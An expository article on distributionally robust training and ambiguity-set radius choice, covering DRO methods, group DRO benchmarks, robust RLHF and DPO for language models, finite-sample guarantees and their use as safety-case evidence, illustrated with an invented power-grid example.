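# Distributionally robust training and the choice of ambiguity-set size for AI safety assurance

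## What is distributionally robust training, and what is a safety case?

Distributionally robust training fits a machine-learning model to perform well under a whole set of probability distributions, not only the one that the training data suggest. It belongs to distributionally robust optimization (DRO), a branch of operations research and statistics in which one chooses a decision or a model to minimize the expected loss under the worst distribution in a stated set. A safety case, a term from safety engineering, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. A developer might offer a mathematical guarantee from DRO as evidence in a safety case.

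### From the average loss to the worst-case loss

Training requires a loss function, which assigns zero to a perfect answer and larger numbers to worse ones. Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), $z$ a case the model may be given, together with its correct answer, and $\ell(\theta, z)$ the loss on that case. Cases arrive at random from some true distribution $P_0$. The expected loss, $\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\ell(\theta, Z)]$, is the average loss over that distribution, roughly what an operator would measure after running the model for a very long time under unchanged conditions. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the expected loss is the failure probability, so results about expected loss carry over to claims about safety.

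Nobody knows the true distribution $P_0$. A developer has only $N$ observed cases, and the usual substitute for $P_0$ is the empirical distribution $\hat P_N$, which gives each case probability $1/N$. Ordinary training picks the $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over these cases. The drawback is that a model or decision chosen because it did well on particular data does worse on new data, even when the new data come from exactly the same distribution. *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), lists the names for this problem in different fields, including "overfitting" in machine learning, the "optimizer's curse" in decision analysis and the "error maximization effect" in finance.

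DRO replaces the single empirical distribution with a set of distributions $\mathcal{P}$, the ambiguity set:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(\theta, Z)]$$

The formula reads from the inside out. For a given model, the inner maximum is the highest expected loss that the model has under any distribution in the set. The outer minimum selects the model for which this worst-case figure is lowest. In most recent work the set has the form

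$$\mathcal{P} = \{P : D(P, \hat P_N) \le r\},$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are. The empirical distribution is then the centre of the set, and $r$, the largest allowed distance from the centre, is its radius.

At radius zero the set contains only its centre, and the formula reduces to ordinary training. At the other extreme the set contains every distribution over the possible cases, including one that puts all its probability on the worst case. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so the worst-case expected loss equals the loss in that case. This is robust optimization, a related method that ignores probabilities and often gives very cautious answers.

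*Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2022) places DRO between these extremes. Its lower limit is the ideal case, a set that contains only the true distribution $P_0$. In practice, a set centred on data shrinks to the empirical distribution as its radius falls to zero, and overfitting returns. The radius can safely approach zero only as data accumulate and the centre approaches $P_0$.

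### Kinds of ambiguity set

The oldest ambiguity sets fix moments, such as the mean and the variance, and include every distribution that matches them. Herbert Scarf used such a set in 1958 to calculate how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and the variance of demand are known. Rahimian and Mehrotra call him arguably the first to take this approach, and they trace the name "distributionally robust optimization" to a 2010 paper by Delage and Ye. Because the mean and the covariance are estimates, Delage and Ye gave their set two size parameters, one for the error in each. They showed how to tune both so that the set contains the true distribution with any desired confidence, given a finite number of independent samples.

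Moment sets have a weakness that more data cannot fix, because very different distributions can share the same mean and variance. According to Kuhn and colleagues, this led researchers in the 2010s to sets centred on the data. In 2013, Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues proposed measuring distance from the centre with a divergence, which measures difference using the ratio of the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcome. The common choices are the Kullback-Leibler (KL) and chi-square divergences.

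Early work on data-centred sets assumed a finite list of possible outcomes. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, among others, removed that restriction in 2018 for sets that use the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. If 1 percent of the mass must move a distance of 3 and the rest stays put, the Wasserstein distance is 0.03. Sagawa and colleagues brought sets built from groups into machine learning in 2020. These sets contain the mixtures of a few named subpopulations, such as summer days and winter days, so the worst distribution is the group on which the model does worst.

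The choice of family can matter more than the choice of radius. KL sets and the usual (Pearson) chi-square sets around the empirical distribution can only reweight observed cases, because any distribution that gives probability to an unobserved case is infinitely far from the centre. With 3,000 data points, a KL radius of about 8 (the natural logarithm of 3,000) admits every possible reweighting, so a larger radius adds nothing. The worst distribution then puts all its weight on the worst observed case. The second limit described above, protection against any outcome, therefore applies to Wasserstein sets, which can include distributions that give probability to unobserved cases, but not to KL or chi-square sets.

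### An invented example: screening a power grid

Suppose a grid operator uses a learned model to screen operating points, each one a combination of demand, generation and line flows. The model flags points that might be insecure, and engineers examine those in detail. This example and its numbers are invented.

The model's loss on an operating point lies between 0 and 1, and a loss of 0.9 or more counts as a failure. On 3,000 independent test points not used in training, the loss averages 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.1 and never exceeds 0.5, so the test has produced no failures. The operator wants a failure probability below 1 in 1,000, and ideally below 1 in 100,000, at 95 percent confidence. A model that failed once in 1,000 cases would average three failures in a test of this size, while one that failed once in 100,000 cases would average 0.03. A test with no failures therefore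 does very little to distinguish the second model from one that fails several times as often.

If we treat the measured mean and standard deviation as exact for now, we can compare the bounds that different ambiguity sets give. Among all distributions of a non-negative loss with mean 0.05, the highest possible probability of a loss of 0.9 or more is 0.05/0.9, or about 5.6 percent. This is Markov's inequality, which Kuhn and colleagues treat as a small DRO problem with an explicit worst distribution. That distribution puts 5.6 percent of the probability at exactly 0.9 and the rest at zero. Knowing the standard deviation makes the set smaller. A loss of 0.9 is 8.5 standard deviations above the mean, and Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability of a deviation that large to $1/8.5^2$, or about 1.4 percent, which is still fourteen times the operator's first target.

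A KL set around the 3,000 test points is wrong in the opposite direction. No observed loss reached 0.9, so every distribution in the set assigns failure a probability of exactly zero, whatever the radius. An operator who read this zero as a safety result would be mistaken, because it shows only that the test contained no failures.

### What a guarantee states

The 3,000 points are a sample, and another sample might have contained a failure. Any honest guarantee has to allow for this, and it does so with two separate probabilities. In the notation used here, with $\hat\theta$ for the model and $\hat L$ for a number computed from the data, the standard form in the survey by Kuhn and colleagues is

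$$\Pr\big[\, \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\ell(\hat\theta, Z)] \le \hat L \,\big] \ge 1 - \eta .$$

The expectation inside the brackets is the average loss, or the failure rate, over the cases the model will meet in operation. The probability outside is taken over random draws of the data set. At 95 percent confidence, $\eta$ is 0.05. If the operator collected a fresh data set many times and recomputed $\hat L$ each time, $\hat L$ would be a true upper limit in at least 95 percent of the repetitions. In the remaining repetitions, the true failure probability is above $\hat L$, the guarantee does not limit how far above, and the operator cannot tell from the data that this has happened. The "1 in 1,000" and the "95 percent" in the grid example are therefore different quantities, and a better figure for one does not make up for a poor figure for the other.

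A statement of this form is a performance bound. A coverage guarantee is the statement that, with a stated confidence, the ambiguity set contains $P_0$. Whenever it does, the worst-case expected loss over the set is at least as high as the true expected loss, so a coverage guarantee implies a performance bound. A performance bound does not imply coverage, because the computed worst-case loss can be a correct upper limit for one particular model even when the set does not contain $P_0$. Either statement is a finite-sample guarantee if its proof holds for the actual number of data points, 3,000 in the example, and not only in the limit of infinite data. In their standard form, both assume that the data are independent draws from the distribution the system will meet in operation. Distribution shift, a difference between the distribution that produced the data and the one met in operation, violates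 that assumption.

A performance bound is easier to obtain if the developer freezes the grid model before collecting the 3,000 test points. The losses are then 3,000 independent draws of a number between 0 and 1, so elementary statistics applies, however large the model is and however it was trained. Robust training may lower the losses, but it does not affect whether the bound is valid.

This reasoning fails if the developer trains the model and certifies it on the same points. For example, a developer might choose among 1,000 candidate models, each with losses that have a true average of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.1. On 3,000 points, each candidate's measured average typically differs from 0.05 by about 0.0018. If these errors are independent across candidates, the lowest measured average will be about 0.044, although that candidate is no better than the other 999. Real training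 searches through far more candidates. A valid bound must then hold for all of them at once, which usually requires either more data or a looser bound.

A coverage guarantee has the required property because it depends on the distribution, not on the model. If $P_0$ is in the set, the worst-case loss of any model is an upper limit on its expected loss under $P_0$, even if the developer trained the model on the same data. The alternative is to set some data aside for testing. This leaves fewer cases to train on, and it stops working once the developer adjusts the model in response to the test result, because the test data are then no longer fresh.

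### Safety cases

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the safety case was formally introduced in the UK nuclear industry in 1965. Defence, car makers and health care have since adopted it. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a safety case should be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" and cover one particular use of the system in one particular setting. The evidence may be factual, historical, analytical, test-based or a matter of expert judgement, so a statistical bound is one of many admissible kinds. The case must also document that all identified risks are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. Someone has to decide what counts as tolerable, because data alone cannot settle it. In the grid example, the operator made that decision by choosing 1 in 1,000.

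A safety case consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and the argument that connects them. For the grid model, the claim might be that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 operating points. The evidence would be the test record and the bound computed from it. The argument would have to justify the assumptions that the 3,000 points resemble the conditions under which the grid will run, that they are independent, and that a loss of 0.9 marks the errors that endanger supply. People sometimes omit the argument. Feakins and colleagues found a published safety-case template for AI in which a claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting them.

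Interest in safety cases for AI grew quickly after *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed them for the most capable general-purpose models, for use in both company self-regulation and government regulation. Feakins and colleagues object that much of the work since then justifies a finished system at release, whereas safety engineers begin the case with the first design decisions and update it until the system is decommissioned. The objection also applies to statistical evidence. If the operator retrains the grid model after a year, the old test results come from a model no longer in use.

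## How is a model trained against the worst distribution in a set?

Ordinary training lowers the average loss by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. Robust training has to lower the highest average loss over all the distributions in the ambiguity set, and there are too many to try one by one. Most methods therefore use duality, an optimization technique that replaces the search over distributions with a search over one extra number.

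That number is a penalty per unit of distance. The original problem excludes any distribution farther than $r$ from the centre. The dual problem allows every distribution, but it subtracts the penalty times the distance from the expected loss and adds the penalty times $r$. Under mild conditions, the two problems have the same answer at the best penalty. Any other penalty gives a dual value at least as high, so a search that stops early may overstate the worst-case loss, which is the less harmful error for a safety claim.

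### Sets that reweight the data

Since KL and chi-square sets only reweight the observed cases, the worst distribution amounts to a list of $N$ weights. Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on example $i$, $\bar\ell$ the average of these losses and $s$ their standard deviation. Let $w_i$ be the new probability of example $i$ divided by its original probability, $1/N$, so that the weights average 1. The chi-square divergence is the average of $(w_i-1)^2$, and the set admits all weights for which this average is at most $r$. The expected loss under the new weights is

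$$\frac1N\sum_i w_i\ell_i \;=\; \bar\ell+\frac1N\sum_i (w_i-1)(\ell_i-\bar\ell).$$

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the last term cannot exceed $\sqrt r$ times $s$. This gives

$$\max_{P\in\mathcal P}\mathbb E_P[\ell(\theta,Z)]\;\le\;\bar\ell+\sqrt{r\,s^2},$$

the average loss plus the square root of the radius times the variance. A computer can minimize the right-hand side as easily as an ordinary average.

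Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, prove the bound this way and state when it is exact. The worst weights would be $w_i = 1+\sqrt r\,(\ell_i-\bar\ell)/s$, and the formula is exact only if none of them is negative, because probabilities cannot be negative. In the invented grid example, the losses average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so a radius of 0.01 raises the worst-case figure to 0.06. Because those losses cannot fall below zero, the formula stays exact up to a radius of 4, where it gives 0.25. At a radius of 25 it gives 0.55, which is too high because no reweighting can raise the average loss above the largest observed loss, 0.5. The formula can also misdirect training at large radii. Its gradient weights each example by $w_i$, so where $w_i$ is negative, gradient descent narrows the spread of losses by making the model worse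 on its easiest examples.

For a KL set the dual is exact:

$$\max_{P\in\mathcal P}\mathbb E_P[\ell(\theta,Z)]=\inf_{\tau>0}\Big\{\tau\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\tau}\Big)+\tau r\Big\}.$$

For a KL set, the multiplier on the constraint is $\tau$, often called the temperature. The worst distribution weights each example in proportion to $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$, so an extra loss of $\tau$ multiplies an example's weight by about 2.7. Each training step finds the best $\tau$ by a one-dimensional search, computes the weights and lowers the weighted loss. At a small radius $r$, the worst-case loss exceeds the average loss by about $\sqrt{2r}$ standard deviations of the loss for a KL set and $\sqrt r$ for a chi-square set, so radii are not directly comparable between the two families.

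Conditional value at risk (CVaR) corresponds to a simpler set, which caps every weight at $1/\alpha$ for some fraction $\alpha$. The worst distribution raises the highest losses to the cap until the probabilities add up to 1. With 3,000 training examples and $\alpha$ at 1 percent, the 30 highest losses receive a probability of 1/30 each and the other 2,970 receive none. The worst-case expected loss is then the average over the worst 1 percent of examples. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 that one can compute it as

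$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_c\Big\{c+\frac1{\alpha N}\sum_i\max(\ell_i-c,\,0)\Big\}.$$

The best $c$ is the threshold that separates the worst fraction of examples from the rest. An example with a loss below $c$ adds nothing to the sum or the gradient, so each training step uses only the worst fraction. Different examples fall into that fraction as the model improves.

The 1 percent CVaR is useful for safety because it is an upper bound on the average loss for any kind of case that makes up at least 1 percent of the data, even if nobody has identified that kind of case. But it uses few examples. With 3,000 examples, it averages only the worst 30, and an average over 30 is roughly ten times as noisy as one over 3,000. Neural networks also train on small random batches, and in a batch of 100 a single example would determine the step. Averaged over many batches, the CVaR of a batch is lower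 than that of the full data set, because the minimization fits a new threshold to each batch.

CVaR also helps interpret the size of a radius. The distribution that keeps only the worst fraction $\alpha$ has a chi-square divergence of $1/\alpha-1$ and a KL divergence of $\log(1/\alpha)$ from the centre. A set that includes the distribution on only the worst 1 percent therefore needs a radius of 99 for chi-square divergence or about 4.6 for KL divergence.

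### Sets that move the data

In a Wasserstein set the data points can move to cases that nobody observed. With $d$ for the distance between two cases and $\lambda$ for the price, the dual is

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda r+\frac1N\sum_i\max_z\big[\ell(\theta,z)-\lambda\,d(z,z_i)\big]\Big\}.$$

Each data point $z_i$ moves to wherever the increase in loss most exceeds the penalty for distance. Suppose the loss never rises by more than $L$ per unit of distance. If the distance penalty is set to $L$ per unit, no move raises the loss by more than its penalty, so every point stays where it is and the worst-case loss is at most $\bar\ell+rL$. The radius $r$ therefore acts as the weight of a penalty on how steeply the loss changes. For example, if the grid model's average loss is 0.05 and its loss rises by at most 2 per unit, a radius of 0.03 adds 0.06 to the average, which gives a bound of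 0.11.

In a linear model the steepness depends on the size of the coefficients, so the penalty is a familiar form of regularization, the general name for techniques that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning*, recount a related result from robust optimization: regression that guards against bounded errors in each input column is the same problem as regression with a penalty on the absolute size of each coefficient.

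A loss that jumps from 0 to 1 at the point of failure has no finite steepness, but the dual still applies. The worst distribution comes from moving the points nearest to failure into failure, as far as the radius allows. If every test point of the grid model lies at least 1.5 units from the nearest failing case, a radius of 0.03 can move at most 0.03/1.5, or 2 percent, of the probability into failure. Meeting the operator's target of 1 in 1,000 at the same radius would require a distance of 30 units.

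For a neural network the maximum over $z$ is itself hard to compute, because the loss has many peaks. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi proposed a way round this in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2018). They fix the price, written $\gamma$, and let the radius follow from it. They also charge for squared distance. Training then repeats three steps:

1. Draw a small batch of training examples.
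2. Starting from each example $z_i$, change the input by a few steps of gradient ascent on $\ell(\theta,z)-\gamma\|z-z_i\|^2$. The result is a nearby case on which the model does worse.
3. Update the parameters by an ordinary descent step, with the changed cases in place of the originals.

A Wasserstein set of radius $r$ around the data contains the distributions that can be reached by moving the data an average squared distance of at most $r^2$. After training, the average of the maximized values plus $\gamma r^2$ is an upper bound on the worst-case loss over this set, for any $r$. The bound is exact when $r^2$ equals the average squared distance that the second step moved the examples.

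The certificate depends on that step finding the true maximum. It does so if $\gamma$ is large enough for the quadratic penalty to outweigh the curvature of the loss, so that the objective has a single peak. This condition rules out the ReLU, the most common network unit, because its kink has no finite curvature. It also favours small sets, because a large $\gamma$ keeps the perturbed examples close to the originals. With a smaller $\gamma$, gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum, and the computed figure can then fall below the true worst case, which the exact dual value never does.

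### Group DRO

For a set built from groups, the obvious method is to train at every step on whichever group currently has the highest average loss, but this tends to be unstable. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, instead keep a weight $q_g$ for each group $g$ and adjust it gradually. At each step the algorithm draws a group at random and an example $z$ from it, and then updates

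$$q_g\leftarrow q_g\,e^{a\,\ell(\theta,z)},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-b\,q_g\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta,z),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are step sizes. Between the two updates it rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. A group on which the model keeps doing badly gains weight exponentially, and its examples then move the parameters further. The method takes less than 5 percent more time than ordinary training. For convex losses, which have no false minima, its error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps. Neural networks do not meet that condition.

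The experiments used data in which an irrelevant feature usually predicts the right answer. For the Waterbirds data set, Sagawa and colleagues pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, so that 95 percent of waterbirds appeared over water and 95 percent of landbirds over land. A network can score well on average by using the background, but it then fails on waterbirds over land, which made up only 56 of the 4,795 training images. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognize blond hair, and the smallest group was blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 images. In MultiNLI, the task was to determine whether one sentence follows from another, and pairs containing negation words such as "never" are usually contradictions.

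The researchers compared group DRO with ordinary training under standard settings, with a much stronger penalty on the size of the parameters, and with early stopping. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Data and setting | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
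| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

The widest gaps in the table overstate the advantage of group DRO, because a strong penalty and early stopping make ordinary training worse on the rare group. In a fairer comparison, where each method used its own best settings, the worst-group accuracies were 63.7 percent for ordinary training and 91.4 for group DRO on Waterbirds, 47.8 and 88.9 on CelebA, and 66.4 and 77.7 on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues also tried fixed weights that made every group count equally throughout training. This reached 88.0 on Waterbirds and 83.3 on CelebA, so most of the gain on images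 came from balancing the groups, and searching for the worst group added only a few points. On MultiNLI the fixed weights scored 64.8, below ordinary training, so the gain there came from the search.

Later work has strengthened the case for plain balancing. Idrissi and colleagues, in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2022), found that methods such as discarding examples until all groups are the same size roughly matched group DRO on similar benchmarks. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson reported similar results that year from training a network in the ordinary way and then refitting only its last layer on a small balanced data set. All of these methods need someone to name the groups, at least in the data used for tuning, and they don't protect against a hazard that corresponds to none of the named groups. Group DRO does tolerate some error in the naming. When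 Sagawa and colleagues replaced the label "male" in CelebA with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, making 64 groups, worst-group accuracy was 78.9 percent, compared with 86.7 percent for the correct groups.

### Does reweighting change the model?

In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2018), Hu and colleagues proved that, for divergence sets and a loss of 1 for each error and 0 otherwise, robust training selects the same classifier as ordinary training. All errors have the same loss, so the worst distribution increases their weights equally, and the worst-case loss depends only on the error rate. For a chi-square set of radius 0.1, an error rate of 2 percent becomes a worst case of 6.4 percent, and 3 percent becomes 8.4, so both methods select the classifier with fewer errors. They extended the result to common smooth losses,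 provided that the model is flexible enough.

Their remedy was to add structure to the set, for example by letting the weights vary between groups but not within them. Two classifiers with the same error rate can then differ in worst-case error, because one may concentrate its errors in a single group. The result also does not cover losses that distinguish a small error from a large one, such as the size of an overload on a power line, or Wasserstein sets, in which the distance to the nearest error matters. It does apply to the simplest safety claim, a limit on the failure probability. For such a claim, a divergence set can give a more cautious estimate of that probability, but there is no reason to expect that training against the set will produce a safer model.

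A second objection is that the choice of weights makes no difference once a large network fits every training example with zero loss, because every weighted average of the losses is then zero too. Sagawa and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues, who made this point in theory in 2014, and Byrd and Lipton, who found in 2019 that reweighting has little effect on neural networks without regularization. The results in the standard rows of the table mostly fit this objection. On CelebA, both methods classified practically every training image correctly, even in the worst group, and both had 41.1 percent test accuracy on that group. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO brings no improvement in this regime, but that is too general, because worst-group accuracy rose from 60.0 to 76.9 percent in their own Waterbirds results. The weights may still matter because training losses approach zero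 without reaching it, and because the weights may affect which of the many perfect fits the network ends up with.

The usual remedy is to regularize, as the strong penalty and early stopping do, until the network can no longer fit every training example. Sagawa and colleagues also added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group and $C$ is a tuned constant. The extra term allows for the greater overfitting of small groups. It raised worst-group accuracy under the strong penalty from 84.6 to 90.5 percent on Waterbirds and from 86.7 to 87.8 percent on CelebA. Fitting every example is less of a problem in Wasserstein training, because the network can still fail on nearby cases.

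### Mislabelled examples and rare hazards

Robust training raises the weight of examples with high losses, and some of those examples are data errors. If 30 of 3,000 training examples have the wrong label and the model has learned the rest, training on the 1 percent CVaR uses only those 30. Robust statistics, an older field, does the opposite and gives outlying data less weight. Kuhn and colleagues observe that many of its estimators result from optimizing against the best distribution in a set instead of the worst.

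Zhai and colleagues combined the two ideas in *DORO: Distributional and Outlier Robust Optimization* (2021). They assume that a small fraction $\epsilon$ of the data may be arbitrarily corrupted. In each batch, the algorithm discards the fraction $\epsilon$ of examples with the highest loss and applies CVaR or chi-square weights to the rest. This steadies training when the discarded examples are errors, but genuine rare hazards can also have high loss, and loss alone does not distinguish the two. In safety work, the few observed failures may be the most valuable data, and DORO would discard them first. A developer who uses it would need to inspect what it removes and also justify the choice of $\epsilon$.

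### Training language models

After a language model's initial training, developers commonly adjust it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of response people prefer. These preferences come from a particular group of people and a particular set of prompts. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how researchers have applied DRO to RLHF by building the ambiguity set around the preference data.

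Jin and colleagues apply chi-square and KL sets to spans within a response. They cut each response into up to eight spans at points where the model's prediction of the next word was uncertain, and in every batch of 256 responses they give more weight to the spans with the highest losses. They trained Llama3-8B on 10,000 mathematics problems. On MATH-500, a test of 500 harder problems, the chi-square version solved 22.4 percent, compared with 18.0 percent for the same method without DRO. It scored 78.7 percent against 73.2 on grade-school problems, and 66.8 against 66.0 on a Spanish translation of those problems. The gain on MATH-500 is 22 problems from a single training run, which is less than two standard errors by a rough calculation. When training and test problems came from the same collection, the robust versions scored 79.8 and 80.1 percent and the ordinary method scored 80.2.

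The radii were 0.1 for the chi-square set and 0.01 for the KL set. Jin and colleagues give no derivation for these values and reuse them for a different model trained to write code. Both sets are small. By the CVaR comparison, the chi-square set is just large enough to include the distribution that drops the easiest 9 percent of spans, and the KL set the one that drops the easiest 1 percent. Both sets are centred on a batch of the model's own outputs, so the radius is a training setting with no link to the conditions of use. Jin and colleagues list the lack of formal guarantees against worst-case safety failures as a limitation.

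*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The Wasserstein version penalizes a steep loss, and the KL version uses exponential weights. With Llama-3.1-8B, the KL version raised the score on an instruction-following test from 0.62 to 0.72–0.75 and on mathematics from 0.03 to 0.22–0.24, but lowered it on multi-step reasoning from 0.44 to 0.34–0.36. The mathematics baseline was weak, since a model less than half the size scored 0.08 after ordinary DPO.

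In these experiments the developer sets the penalty strength or the temperature $\tau$ in advance, not the radius. With $\tau$ fixed, the KL radius depends on the current losses, so it changes during training and can be very large. Xu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.005 for one of the 8B models. At that temperature, their formula gives an example about 500 million times the weight of another whose loss is 0.1 lower. Almost all the weight can then fall on the single worst example, which implies a far larger ambiguity set than the KL radius of 0.01 in the work of Jin and colleagues. For the Wasserstein version, the developer must also choose how to measure the distance between texts, and *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the chosen distance may not match human judgements of similarity.

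Group DRO has also been applied to language models, in a form that has no radius. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, group mathematics problems by how often the model currently solves them, and give more weight to groups with high losses. For three Qwen3 models of increasing size, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds rose from 50.7 to 55.7 percent, from 56.3 to 63.7 and from 62.0 to 67.6. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, which biases them upward, and Panaganti and colleagues call the work exploratory. Early in training, the extra weight went to problems the model could already solve fairly often rather than to the hardest ones. This is probably because the loss in this kind of training compares a model's attempts at a problem with one another. When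 every attempt fails, there is no difference to learn from and the loss is close to zero.

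## How large must the set be to contain the true distribution?

Jin and colleagues chose their radii for language models without a derivation. The oldest rule for deriving a radius is to make the ambiguity set large enough to contain the true distribution $P_0$ with a chosen confidence:

$$\Pr[P_0\in\mathcal P]\ge 1-\eta .$$

The probability is again over random draws of the data, and each draw gives the ambiguity set a new centre. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn compare such a set to a statistical test in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015), the first version of their 2018 paper. The set contains every distribution that the data do not rule out.

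### From coverage to a bound on every model

The proof that coverage bounds the true loss takes a few lines. Suppose that $P_0$ lies in the set. For any model $\theta$, the true expected loss is then one of the values over which the inner maximum runs, so it cannot exceed that maximum. The supposition does not involve $\theta$, so the conclusion holds for all models together. Since $P_0$ lies in the set with probability at least $1-\eta$,

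$$\Pr\Big[\,\mathbb E_{P_0}[\ell(\theta,Z)]\le\max_{P\in\mathcal P}\mathbb E_P[\ell(\theta,Z)]\ \text{ for every }\theta\,\Big]\ge 1-\eta .$$

The words "for every $\theta$" are inside the brackets, so at 95 percent confidence the bound holds for every model at once on all but 5 percent of data sets. The developer can therefore train on the same data. As Kuhn and colleagues point out, the guarantee also holds for all loss functions at once. A grid operator who decides after seeing the data that a loss of 0.8 should already count as a failure therefore doesn't need a new proof.

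A valid bound can be useless because it is infinite. Suppose the loss grows with the square of a quantity that has no upper limit, as the heating of a power line grows with the square of the current. In a Wasserstein set of radius $r$, a share $r/\rho$ of the probability can move a distance $\rho$, which adds about $r\rho$ to the expected loss. Since $\rho$ can be arbitrarily large, the worst-case expected loss is infinite at every positive radius. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use this example to show why they need a loss that grows no faster than linearly.

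KL and chi-square sets only reweight the observed cases, so they cannot meet the coverage criterion for continuous quantities. A continuous distribution gives zero probability to any list of 3,000 exact values, so the set contains $P_0$ with probability zero, whatever its radius. Meeting the criterion for continuous data requires a different kind of set, usually a Wasserstein set. Divergence sets can meet it only when the data fall into categories.

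### The radius of a Wasserstein set

The radius must be large enough to exceed the Wasserstein distance $W$ between the true distribution and the data for 95 percent of samples. Rahimian and Mehrotra describe an early proposal by Pflug and Wozabal to set $r = C N^{-1/d}/\eta$, where $C$ is a constant, $N$ is the number of data points, $d$ is the number of quantities that describe a case, and $\eta$ is the allowed probability of failure. Under this formula, raising the confidence from 95 to 99.9 percent multiplies the radius by 50.

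Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, proved a much better result, and Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn turned it into a radius. They assume that the true distribution has a light tail, which means that for some exponent $a>1$ the average

$$A=\mathbb E_{P_0}\big[e^{\|Z\|^a}\big]$$

is finite. A normal distribution satisfies this condition, and so does any distribution confined to a bounded region. A distribution whose tail falls off exactly exponentially does not, because $a$ has to exceed 1. Under this assumption, for any radius $r$ up to 1 and any dimension other than 2,

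$$\Pr\big[W(P_0,\hat P_N)\ge r\big]\le c_1\,e^{-c_2Nr^{\max(d,2)}},$$

where the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend only on $a$, $A$ and $d$. The left-hand side is the chance that the set misses the true distribution. Setting the right-hand side equal to $\eta$ and solving for $r$ gives

$$r_N(\eta)=\left(\frac{\ln(c_1/\eta)}{c_2N}\right)^{1/\max(d,2)} .$$

The formula applies once $N$ is at least $\ln(c_1/\eta)/c_2$. With less data, the radius is larger than 1 and the exponent changes to $1/a$. In two dimensions, the formula is similar but more complicated.

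Raising the confidence level now increases the radius only slightly, because $\eta$ appears only inside a logarithm. In ten dimensions, going from 95 to 99.9 percent raises the radius by at most 9 percent. But in more than two dimensions the radius shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/d}$, so halving it takes $2^d$ times as much data.

### Unknown constants

To compute a number from this formula, a developer needs $c_1$ and $c_2$, which depend on the tail of the distribution that the developer is trying to learn about. Suppose that a quantity usually stays below 1 but takes the value 10 once in a million cases. With $a=1.5$, that one value contributes about 54 million to the average $A$. A sample of 3,000 has only a 0.3 percent chance of containing it, so the developer would almost never learn from the data that $A$ is so large. The developer therefore has to make an assumption about the tail,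 which is awkward in safety work because the probability of extreme cases is often what the developer needs to find out.

The developer can avoid the tail by assuming limits on every quantity. The radius is then proportional to the width of the region between those limits, so generous limits give a large radius. A third approach, which Jiang and Guan proposed, is to smooth the data into a continuous density so that a divergence set can contain a continuous $P_0$. The radius then depends on how closely the smoothed density follows the true one, which the developer doesn't know either.

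Researchers in the field have been frank about this. Rahimian and Mehrotra write of radii based on such constants that "such proposals are not practical", and Chen and Paschalidis call the formula above "not of practical use". Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn themselves say that it gives "over-conservative solutions", for three reasons:

- Even with constants computed from the proof, the resulting set is larger than necessary, so it misses $P_0$ far less often than $\eta$ allows.
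- The worst-case loss may be a correct upper limit even when the set misses $P_0$.
- The formula uses only the number of data points and ignores what they look like.

They advise developers to tune the radius on the data instead.

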